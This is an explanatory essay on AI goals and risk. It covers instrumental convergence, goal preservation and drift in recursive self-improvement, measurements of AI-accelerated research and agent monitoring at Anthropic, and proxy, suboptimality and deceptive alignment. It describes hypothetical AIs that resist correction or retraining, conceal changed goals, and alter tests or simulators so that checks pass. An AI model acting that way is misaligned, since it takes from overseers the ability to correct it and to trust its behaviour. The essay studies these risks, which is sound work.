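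His reply supports the claim that many agents would pursue power, but not that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they might predictably be averse to seeking power or use it well. An agent's expected utility includes everything it cares about, so one that cares enough about the law will not rob the bank. The probability claim is partly about how many of the AI systems we build will have such scruples, and neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence can settle it.

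### Costs and rivals

Even an agent without scruples has to weigh what it would gain from more resources against what it might lose. Bostrom says competition may change this calculation. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. One that doesn't know whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic problems that he says we don't fully understand. It might suspect that another superintelligence is simulating its world, and act partly on its guesses about what kind of simulation it is in.

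One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Likewise, if a superintelligence wanted the steel in our cities and had no reason to let us keep it, it could be sure of getting the steel only if we couldn't stop it.

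Our ability to resist or to offer something in return might give a machine a reason to cooperate with us. Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange things so that an agent with an arbitrary goal serves that goal best by cooperating with them. A paperclip maximizer that could not yet run its own mines might trade fairly with the people who could. However, if it later expected to make more paperclips by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. How long the cooperation lasted would depend on how quickly the machine stopped needing us.

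## What happens to goals in an intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than we can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine is the last invention we need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (passage quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*).

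Most of Good's argument is about the machine's abilities, but his proviso is about its goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that the machine will meet this proviso just because its abilities grow.

### How fast it might go

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

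Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A student who doubles her revision hours applies more optimisation power, and recalcitrance rises when she reaches the harder chapters.

At first, people do most of the work of improving the system. In an intelligence explosion, the system does most of it, so optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence. The simplest assumption is that the two are proportional. If I is the system's intelligence and R is its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, we can choose units in which intelligence grows at a rate of I / R. If I and R both start at 1, intelligence initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, and its later growth depends on how R changes.

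| Recalcitrance | Level after t years | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (R = 1) | e^t | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| Falling (R = 1/I) | 1 / (1 − t) | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Rising in proportion (R = I) | 1 + t | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula reaches infinity after one year, so the assumption must break down before then. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, because the greater difficulty of the work exactly cancels the system's greater ability. In all three cases the system does all the work of improving itself, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion.

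Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using an economic model of AI research. In the model, acceleration is self-sustaining only if each gain speeds up further progress by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. They conclude that even fully automated research might not lead to Good's explosion, and that an acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process to zero, the total falls only from 100 to 50.

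Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth curve depends partly on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. If that score rises by the same number of points every year, growth looks linear on the ECI but exponential on the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, which is the exponential of the score.

### Why the goal might survive

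Bostrom's ratio doesn't include the system's goals, so it applies equally to a paperclip maximizer and a benevolent machine. If greater intelligence doesn't correct a bad goal, the system's initial goals matter a great deal.

Bostrom's claim that a machine which starts with a terrible goal will keep it relies on goal-content integrity, the instrumental aim of keeping one's final goals, and doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

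The usual illustration, which Arbital uses, is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill. He predicts that taking it would lead to more deaths, which he doesn't want. He might be perfectly happy with the result afterward, but he makes the decision with the values he has before taking the pill.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is. One upgrade would double its output without changing its goal. Another would make it ten times as capable but also make it care about human welfare, and it would then make hardly any paperclips. It chooses the first upgrade, even if it understands that the second would make it kinder.

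Learning can correct an agent's beliefs without correcting its goals, even though this reasoning seems to protect mistaken beliefs too. Someone who thinks the sky is green will not want to become a person who thinks it is blue, because she expects that person to be wrong. Arbital's answer is that she can also see that the sky might be blue, and that looking out of the window would tell her, so she has a reason by her own lights to let the evidence decide. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let its goal depend on an observation, because it doesn't expect to produce more paperclips by risking a change in what it wants. This difference would be smaller for a machine that was unsure what its goal was and tried to find out, like the one Petersen imagined.

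*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. This may be right, but it might make little difference to a machine that scores every action, including changes to itself, by its present utility function. Such a machine would refuse a change of goals that scored worse than keeping its current ones, whether or not accepting would be irrational.

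### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

The first is social signalling. An agent may lose good deals if potential partners don't trust it to do its part. If others can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. A paperclip maximizer could gain more paperclips from the resulting deals than it lost by keeping promises it would otherwise have broken.

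Others may also have preferences about an agent's goals, and the agent might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. If a mining company would supply steel only to machines that cared about its workers, a paperclip maximizer might decide to start caring about them. This differs from signalling because the company values the change itself, rather than treating it as a sign of how the machine will behave.

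The agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. An agent with that goal would take a pill that made it more compassionate.

Finally, an agent may discard part of its utility function if it could probably make better use of the memory that part takes up. Suppose a clause about paperclips on Neptune takes up memory that could otherwise help make five more paperclips. If the clause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, and would then be worth a thousand paperclips, its expected value is one paperclip, so the agent deletes it.

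In three of these cases, the agent has reason to change its goals because the effects would serve its present ones. In the other, having different goals is itself something the agent wants. None of the cases gives a machine a general reason to move towards human values, though in the first two, people who have something to offer the machine could influence it.

People often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though she may not like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in her values. People's goals are also unclear and inconsistent, so some apparent changes may be self-discovery. These explanations fit the list of exceptions, but they make it hard to tell from human lives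 how firmly an agent will hold on to a goal.

### Lock-in or drift

Lock-in occurs when a goal becomes permanent because the agent that has it can prevent anything from changing it. An advanced program could protect its goal by copying itself exactly, keeping backups and testing a new version before handing over control. If it had no serious rivals, nobody else could force it to change the goal. Each gain in intelligence would make it better at protecting the goal, so the goal might become more secure as the explosion went on.

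A system's goal might drift during an intelligence explosion even if the system wants to keep it. Gandhi knows what his pill would do to his goals, but a neural network may have no separate component that stores its goal, and a redesign might change the goal without anyone noticing. Even a careful agent may have to reinterpret its goal when it abandons the concepts used to define that goal, as in Taylor's argument about ontologies. According to Arbital, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing power. Perhaps a system can supervise its own retraining properly only for goals about its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Many human-friendly goals would then be unstable, and a system that began with one might not keep it.

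An agent might also knowingly accept the risk of drift. Suppose the paperclip maximizer can choose a third upgrade, which would make it ten times as productive but has a 30% chance of destroying its interest in paperclips. The expected output is 7 million paperclips, against 2 million for the safe upgrade, so it takes the risk. If it takes five such risks in a row, it has only about a 17% chance of still wanting paperclips, even though each risk was the choice with the highest expected paperclip output.

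Small risks can also add up. If each redesign independently has a probability p of changing the goal, the chance that the goal is unchanged after n redesigns is (1 − p)^n. After 100 redesigns, this is about 37% if p is 1% and about 90% if p is 0.1%. But if p starts at 1% and halves with each redesign, the goal has about a 98% chance of surviving any number of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent would learn to preserve its goals quickly enough, and nobody has measured that for a system that redesigns itself.

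Goal drift wouldn't be much of a safeguard. It could replace a good initial goal as well as a bad one, and a paperclip maximizer that lost its original goal might start maximizing staples instead. Drift would help people only if something steered it towards goals that were good for them.

### Building a successor

An AI might build a successor instead of changing itself. It would then face the same problem its makers faced, which is how to give a more intelligent mind the intended goal. If it didn't know how, it might reasonably hesitate to build the successor, as Bostrom's singleton might hesitate over a technology that threatened its stability.

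How long the AI hesitated to build a successor would depend on how much it stood to gain. Suppose a successor would make ten times as many paperclips if it shared the AI's goal, and none if it didn't. Building it would be worthwhile if the chance of passing on the goal were above 10%. If the AI already controlled nearly everything and a successor could raise output by only 5%, that chance would have to be above about 95%. So an AI with no rivals might wait until it had solved its own alignment problem, while one that expected a rival to build something stronger might decide that waiting was riskier.

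Such hesitation could slow an explosion, but only if the AI has a lasting goal and decides whether to build its successor. An AI that does the research because its employer tells it to might help build a successor with quite different goals. An AI that hesitates could also become more capable without a redesign, by running faster or making copies of itself that start with the same goal.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

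Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument for existential risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They accept both of its premises, the prospect of uncontrollable superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis, but only if the word means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence, the kind people have, including the ability to reflect on goals. The second requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises.

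Müller and Cannon also argue that neither sense of "intelligence" works for both premises. A chess program is already superhuman, but it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to consider more than the game and notice, for instance, that it could win by killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would not also ask whether winning mattered. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. According to the standard argument, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason for its reasoning to be limited in this way.

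The best reply is that the program could consider both thoughts and still try to win, so we don't have to draw the line there. The paperclip maximizer likewise understood the ethics committee and still took the hospital's beds. Gandhi refuses the pill because he reflects on what it would do to his goals. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", but Bostrom's claim requires only that an agent could reflect and still keep almost any goal.

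One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this reply. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general has the flexibility that would make an AI dangerous, but she uses it to choose instrumental goals and needn't ask whether her side deserves to win. Generals do occasionally change sides, and Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds. But the weak form of the thesis requires only one possible general intelligence that doesn't revise its goals in this way.

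They consider two assumptions that might repair the argument. The first is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other, so the AI has nothing to discover. The second is that the AI could see what was right and not be moved by it. They say that the second assumption would need a substantial defence, and that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. It does need a defence, which Hume's theory of motivation is meant to provide. But on the orthogonality thesis, an agent can know what is right and pursue something else, so defending the assumption helps to defend the thesis.

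The explosion may not require general intelligence in their sense. Good imagined a machine that surpassed us at everything, but the feedback he described needs only skill at designing AI. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research accelerate while broader ones that matter to the economy do not. But a narrow system might be easier to control, so anyone who answers the objection this way still has to explain how the system would escape.

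The objection does identify a weakness in the evidence. Designs such as AIXI show that goals and skill can be separate, but they have no way to revise their goals, so they don't show what goals a system would end up with if it did revise them. This makes it harder to estimate how likely bad goals are. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

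### How far AI now improves AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5.

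Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude researched how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so an AI was grading AI's contribution. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By their figures, AI developers need about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance from a given amount of computing, to raise a model's ECI score by one point. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. So a one-point gain must increase research effort by about 15% to produce the next one without more people or computers.

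They then estimated the actual increase per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also think each additional point raises productivity by more than the last, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

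*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If each point of improvement leads to another 0.6 points in the next development cycle, a one-point gain never grows beyond 2.5 points in total. If each leads to 1.1 points, the gains keep growing. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

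The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was unsure of the figure, and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

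In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

METR's finding is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that the process sustains itself. Useful assistants could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. The finding also doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% is an average over an earlier period. Cunningham works at METR, so the two results aren't entirely independent. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

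### Time to correct mistakes

These measurements matter for the models' goals mainly because they help estimate how long people have to find mistakes. They don't measure the goals themselves. Writers on AI call the transition to superintelligence a takeoff, which they consider slow if it takes years or decades and fast if it takes days or months.

Suppose developers need six months to find and train out a fault in a system's goals. In the table above, a system with constant recalcitrance doesn't quite double in that time. With falling recalcitrance, every doubling after the first would fit into those six months, so the developers would be correcting a system that no longer existed. A slower takeoff would let them study several generations and let outsiders respond to what they found. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which depended on having time to test the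 model before release.

If AI does most of the work, more may happen each month, leaving people less time to check each step. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any moment. Raj reports that an automated monitor checked every action, and that the monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It is hard to check whether a model has the right goals, so progress in capabilities could speed up while research on models' goals does not.

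An agent that wants to keep its goals (goal-content integrity) has reason to resist correction, so extra time helps developers only if they find a fault in those goals while they can still overrule the agent. A slow takeoff lengthens that period, but it could also give more companies time to build their own systems, including companies that take less care.

The speed of a takeoff is partly a choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A slowdown would give developers more time for testing, but that helps only if the tests reveal any fault in a model's goals. If the goals differ from the intended ones only in situations that nobody tests, developers could pass the fault on through every generation of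 models, even in a slow takeoff.

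## Suboptimal alignment: goals that are almost right or only look right

An AI can pass its developers' tests and still have the wrong goal. Its goal might be close to the intended one, as when a tutor cares about his pupils' marks instead of what they learn. Or its goal might be very different, and it might behave well only because an error or limit in its reasoning stops it from finding better ways to achieve that goal. "Suboptimal alignment" can mean either problem, but "suboptimality alignment" is a technical term for good behaviour that depends on a flaw in reasoning.

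### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They discuss neural networks that are optimisers, which search through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. Developers choose a training objective, such as a reward for clean floors, and adjust the network until it scores well. If this produces an optimiser, the developers haven't written its goal, which only has to produce good scores on the training examples.

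An optimiser is suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong goal but does well in training because of some defect in its reasoning. It might lack computing power or information, or make decisions badly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed, so it cleans well and earns high scores. If it learned that the dirt still existed, it would have no reason to clean.

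The robot that wants less stuff is suboptimality aligned because its mistake makes it useful. A robot that wanted clean floors and sometimes broke a vase would not be, since it would have the right goal and its mistakes would make it less useful.

Hubinger and colleagues think a more realistic case is an AI that has found a simple way to achieve its goal but not yet a complicated one. Suppose a customer service AI's goal is to have as few open complaints as possible. At first, the only way it can find to do this is to solve people's problems. Later it finds a way to make the complaint form so confusing that nobody finishes it.

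### Proxies, approximations and deception

Hubinger and colleagues also describe proxy alignment, in which the AI pursues something that was only correlated with the training objective. One robot wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It keeps the floors clean until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it cleans floors until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead.

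In approximate alignment, the AI's goal is roughly the training objective, but the network can't represent that objective exactly. In deceptive alignment, which is the scheming in Carlsmith's counting argument, the AI understands the training objective but pursues it only as an instrumental goal.

| Type of alignment | Why the AI does well in training | What could end the good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
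| Proxy | Its goal and the training objective call for the same actions | New circumstances |
| Approximate | Its goal is nearly the training objective | A case where the small difference matters |
| Suboptimality | A flaw hides a better way to achieve its goal | Correcting the flaw |
| Deceptive | It sees that behaving well serves its goal for now | A chance to stop behaving well and get away with it |

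Better reasoning could turn a suboptimality-aligned AI into a deceptive one, because suboptimality alignment requires bad reasoning and deceptive alignment requires good reasoning. For example, the robot that wants less stuff might learn that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt, but keep cleaning because it also realises that its owners would otherwise retrain it. Its owners would then see no change in its behaviour.

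Even simple goals can be hard to tell apart. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A robot that wants light and a robot that wants to press buttons will both keep pressing the button, so developers who select robots by their behaviour can't distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because many wrong goals fit the training data, most optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong goal. But this argument counts the possible goals without establishing how likely training is to produce each one.

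They do suggest that training might favour proxies because proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe would slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later, and it is much easier to dislike pain. But they say there is no complete theory of what makes an AI look aligned without being so, and their robot examples are hypothetical.

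### Why self-improvement matters

An AI that improves itself will correct false beliefs, find better strategies and acquire more computing power. Any of these gains could remove the limitation that kept it well behaved. The robot that wants less stuff would welcome a better theory of matter, because its false beliefs make it worse at getting what it wants. Goal-content integrity would give it no reason to refuse, since its goal would stay the same. Developers could confirm that an upgrade had left the AI's goal unchanged and still be surprised by what it did next. If the AI had no serious rivals by then, it might also be able to lock that goal in.

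A weaker AI may therefore have behaved well because of its goal, its limitations, or both. Removing the limitations isn't always bad, since an AI with the right goal would do less accidental harm as its reasoning improved. But developers who have only watched a weak system's behaviour may not know whether its goal is right.

### A goal with something missing

An AI can also do harm without any flaw in its reasoning if its goal leaves out something people care about. Suppose an AI has 100 units of some resource to divide between two goods, a and b. People want both, but the AI values only a, so it puts all 100 units into a. How much people lose depends on how the goods combine.

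| True value | Even split | The AI's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(a × b) | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| √a + √b | 14.1 | 10 | 29% |

The AI makes the same mistake in both rows, but the loss depends on how the two goods combine. With √(a × b), each good is worthless without the other, as food is to someone with no water. With √a + √b, each good is worth having by itself, so people lose some of the value but keep most of it.

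Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete goals. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. Each attribute has a minimum level, and the AI's utility function counts only some of the attributes. If the AI's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute it doesn't count will be at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could give up a little of that attribute to get more of something it does count. This isn't necessarily bad, since the minimum might be an acceptable level.

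Their main theorem has two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute that the AI doesn't count has a low enough floor.

If both hold, optimising an incomplete goal will eventually push people's utility below any given level, whatever the goal and the method of optimising it. In the example with two goods, neither good can fall below zero, so the loss has a limit. If b were the health of a river, which can keep getting worse long after people have stopped benefiting from it, they might lose far more.

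Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they give the AI only the first two as goals because those are easier to measure. Total value rises for a while and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

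The early rise could mislead anyone who checked the results too soon. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. Early in training, answers that score higher are also better. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards unusual answers, of a kind that was rare in the data used to build the scoring system, and superficial features can then raise the score. Greater ability does not necessarily help. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true one.

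One weakness of the theorem is that it assumes every attribute competes with the others for resources. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values*, someone pointed out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. If b were a by-product of a, the AI would produce plenty of b without valuing it.

### Counting everything and still getting it wrong

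The philosopher Sven Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, thought Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but too narrow. An AI's goal could include everything people care about and still be simpler than what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had not considered goals like this, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* does.

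In the earlier example of two goods, the true value is √(a × b). An AI that maximises 0.9a + 0.1b counts both goods but spends all 100 units on a, for a true value of 0. An AI that maximises a^0.9 × b^0.1 spends 90 on a and 10 on b, for a true value of 30 out of a possible 50. Both AIs give a too much weight, but only the first loses all the value, because it treats the goods as interchangeable.

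*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a more general result. If no attribute can be increased from a given state without reducing another, then some AI that values every attribute will like that state best. For example, a restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and still cook as many cheap, nasty meals as its budget allows.

The same paper considers how well a test can screen out such goals. In its example, an AI controls two railway switches, so it can produce four outcomes, one of which is a crash. The AI agrees exactly with people about the other three but rates the crash highest. If people consider no outcome perfect, one disagreement like this is always enough to cause a catastrophe. With 20 switches there would be more than a million outcomes, and the AI could agree with people about all but one.

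These proofs show only that such goals exist. Cross and colleagues say one of their constructions is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Adding something to a goal can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an AI that gets a small reward for having the means to its real goal. Suppose the AI earns 100 points each time it achieves the real goal, but doing so takes about 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designers also award 5 points for every step the AI spends holding the means, it will earn the most by holding them forever and never achieving the real goal.

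### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim of this kind in *Value is Fragile*, an essay from January 2009. He argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it reliably inherits the details of human morality. As Carlsmith recounts, Yudkowsky thinks losing just one of several parts of human value could be enough to cause this. An AI that understood everything except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. An AI that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that produced pleasant illusions, and one that didn't care about consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing things that felt nothing.

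Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, objected that these are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. An AI that has no notion of boredom has a different sort of flaw from one that gets bored a little too soon, and examples of the first don't show that the second would be a disaster.

A more general argument for fragility is that a slightly wrong utility function mostly agrees with the right one in familiar situations, but may not elsewhere. A powerful optimiser considers a far larger range of possibilities, including very strange ones. The state that scores highest under the wrong function might then score no better under the right one than a state chosen at random. Since most random arrangements of matter are worthless to us, the state the AI brings about would probably be worthless too.

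How far the agreement breaks down depends on the kind of error in the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the true goal and the error take extreme values. Suppose a company hires whichever of 1,000 applicants does best on a test. If the test is slightly noisy, the top scorer is probably very good. If ten applicants have stolen the answers, the company will hire one of them. Harder optimisation keeps helping when extreme errors are rarer than extremely good outcomes, but it becomes useless and then harmful as those errors become more common.

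Carlsmith worries that the fragility argument proves too much. Nothing in it is specific to AI, so if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, the differences between people might be enough too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine, and Yudkowsky's examples imply that their values would ruin the future. People who want to maximise pleasure might disagree slightly about what pleasure is, and each would think the others were wasting the universe. A person's values can also change after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith says that, taken far enough, the argument would lead someone to trust only himself, exactly as he is now.

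He borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander to explain how people who usually agree could come to disagree so much. On part of the San Francisco area's rail network, every line goes the same way, so it doesn't matter which train you take. Further on, the lines separate and end at opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral systems imply that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they imply very different things if an optimiser takes them to extremes.

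Perhaps people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He still doesn't accept the bleak conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would produce a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, some imperfect matches are good enough, and the question is whether an AI's values could be as close to ours as another person's are. He suggests that if differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, this might also help us work out which differences between people and AI systems matter.

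### Why the AI might not correct the error

A superintelligence would not necessarily notice and correct a goal that differed from the intended one. When an agent has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky says in a passage Carlsmith quotes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A wrong goal has no such effect. The AI that values only a gets exactly what it wants when it spends all 100 units on a.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI can fully understand an error in its goals and have no automatic reason to fix it. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes. Some people who understand this still decide not to have children.

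An AI whose goal referred to what people intended, like the machine Petersen imagined, would have a reason to fix the error, but developers would have to give it that goal.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI has no inherent values, only an objective function that people program, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify that function completely and correctly. This account fits the AI that values only a but not the robot that wants less stuff, because the robot's developers asked for clean floors and training produced a different goal.

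### Would approximate values be enough?

Some errors in a goal do little harm however hard the AI optimises. Suppose its utility function is the true one plus an error that always lies between 0 and 1. The outcome it chooses can be at most one point worse than the best, because a larger loss would outweigh anything the error could add. If one point is a small loss, the future will still be good. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar argument and concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, but fragile while someone is still trying to define them.

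This is consistent with the railway example, where the AI was wrong about only one outcome, but by as much as the scale allowed. A test of how often an AI agrees with people limits how often it is wrong but not how wrong it can be, and a powerful optimiser tends to find the outcomes its goal overrates most. So whether approximate values are enough depends on the largest error within the AI's reach, which average performance on a test doesn't reveal.

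Developers could also limit how hard the AI optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans, and an error in its goal gives the highest score to a disastrous one. A maximiser will choose that plan, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a 1% chance of choosing it.

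Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some limit of this sort is necessary for an AI with a fixed goal about outcomes. They imagine an AI that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, risking a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI would be harmless because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

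They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. Roughly, it is the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. They divide by this chance because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to cover alternatives. If picking out a safe outcome took 1,000 bits and the chance were one in a million, the goal would need about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is easily manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

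Their proof also assumes that when the AI learns how good one outcome is, it learns nothing about any other. A second version lets it generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People generalise much more than this. Someone who knows that it is bad to poison a reservoir doesn't need separate instructions about wells. If AI systems learn values in a similar way, they may need far less information than the bound suggests.

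Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information people provide, there is some goal that an AI could optimise to a limited degree and do better than an AI that knows nothing. Developers already limit optimisation this way when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But the proof doesn't show where the right limit is, and limits reduce what the AI can achieve, so a developer competing with others would be tempted to loosen them.

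### Correcting the goal as it goes

People could also keep revising an imperfect goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human contracts leave most things out too, but law and culture help fill the gaps. A caterer whose contract doesn't mention poison still knows not to serve it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI that can fill gaps the same way, though the AI would also need a reason to follow the rules it learned.

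Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens if people can replace the AI's goal at regular intervals. If the AI might sacrifice any amount of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. But if it never wastes resources, people can tell it to pursue whatever they currently care about most, watch the results, and give it a new goal. Suppose a world starts with 80 units of a and 20 of b, and true value is √(a × b). An AI that values only b will increase true value until the split is even, and people should then stop it. If the AI can also leave everything outside its current goal unchanged, repeated corrections will eventually lead to the best possible state. That would be hard in practice because the AI would have to protect many things that nobody has written down.

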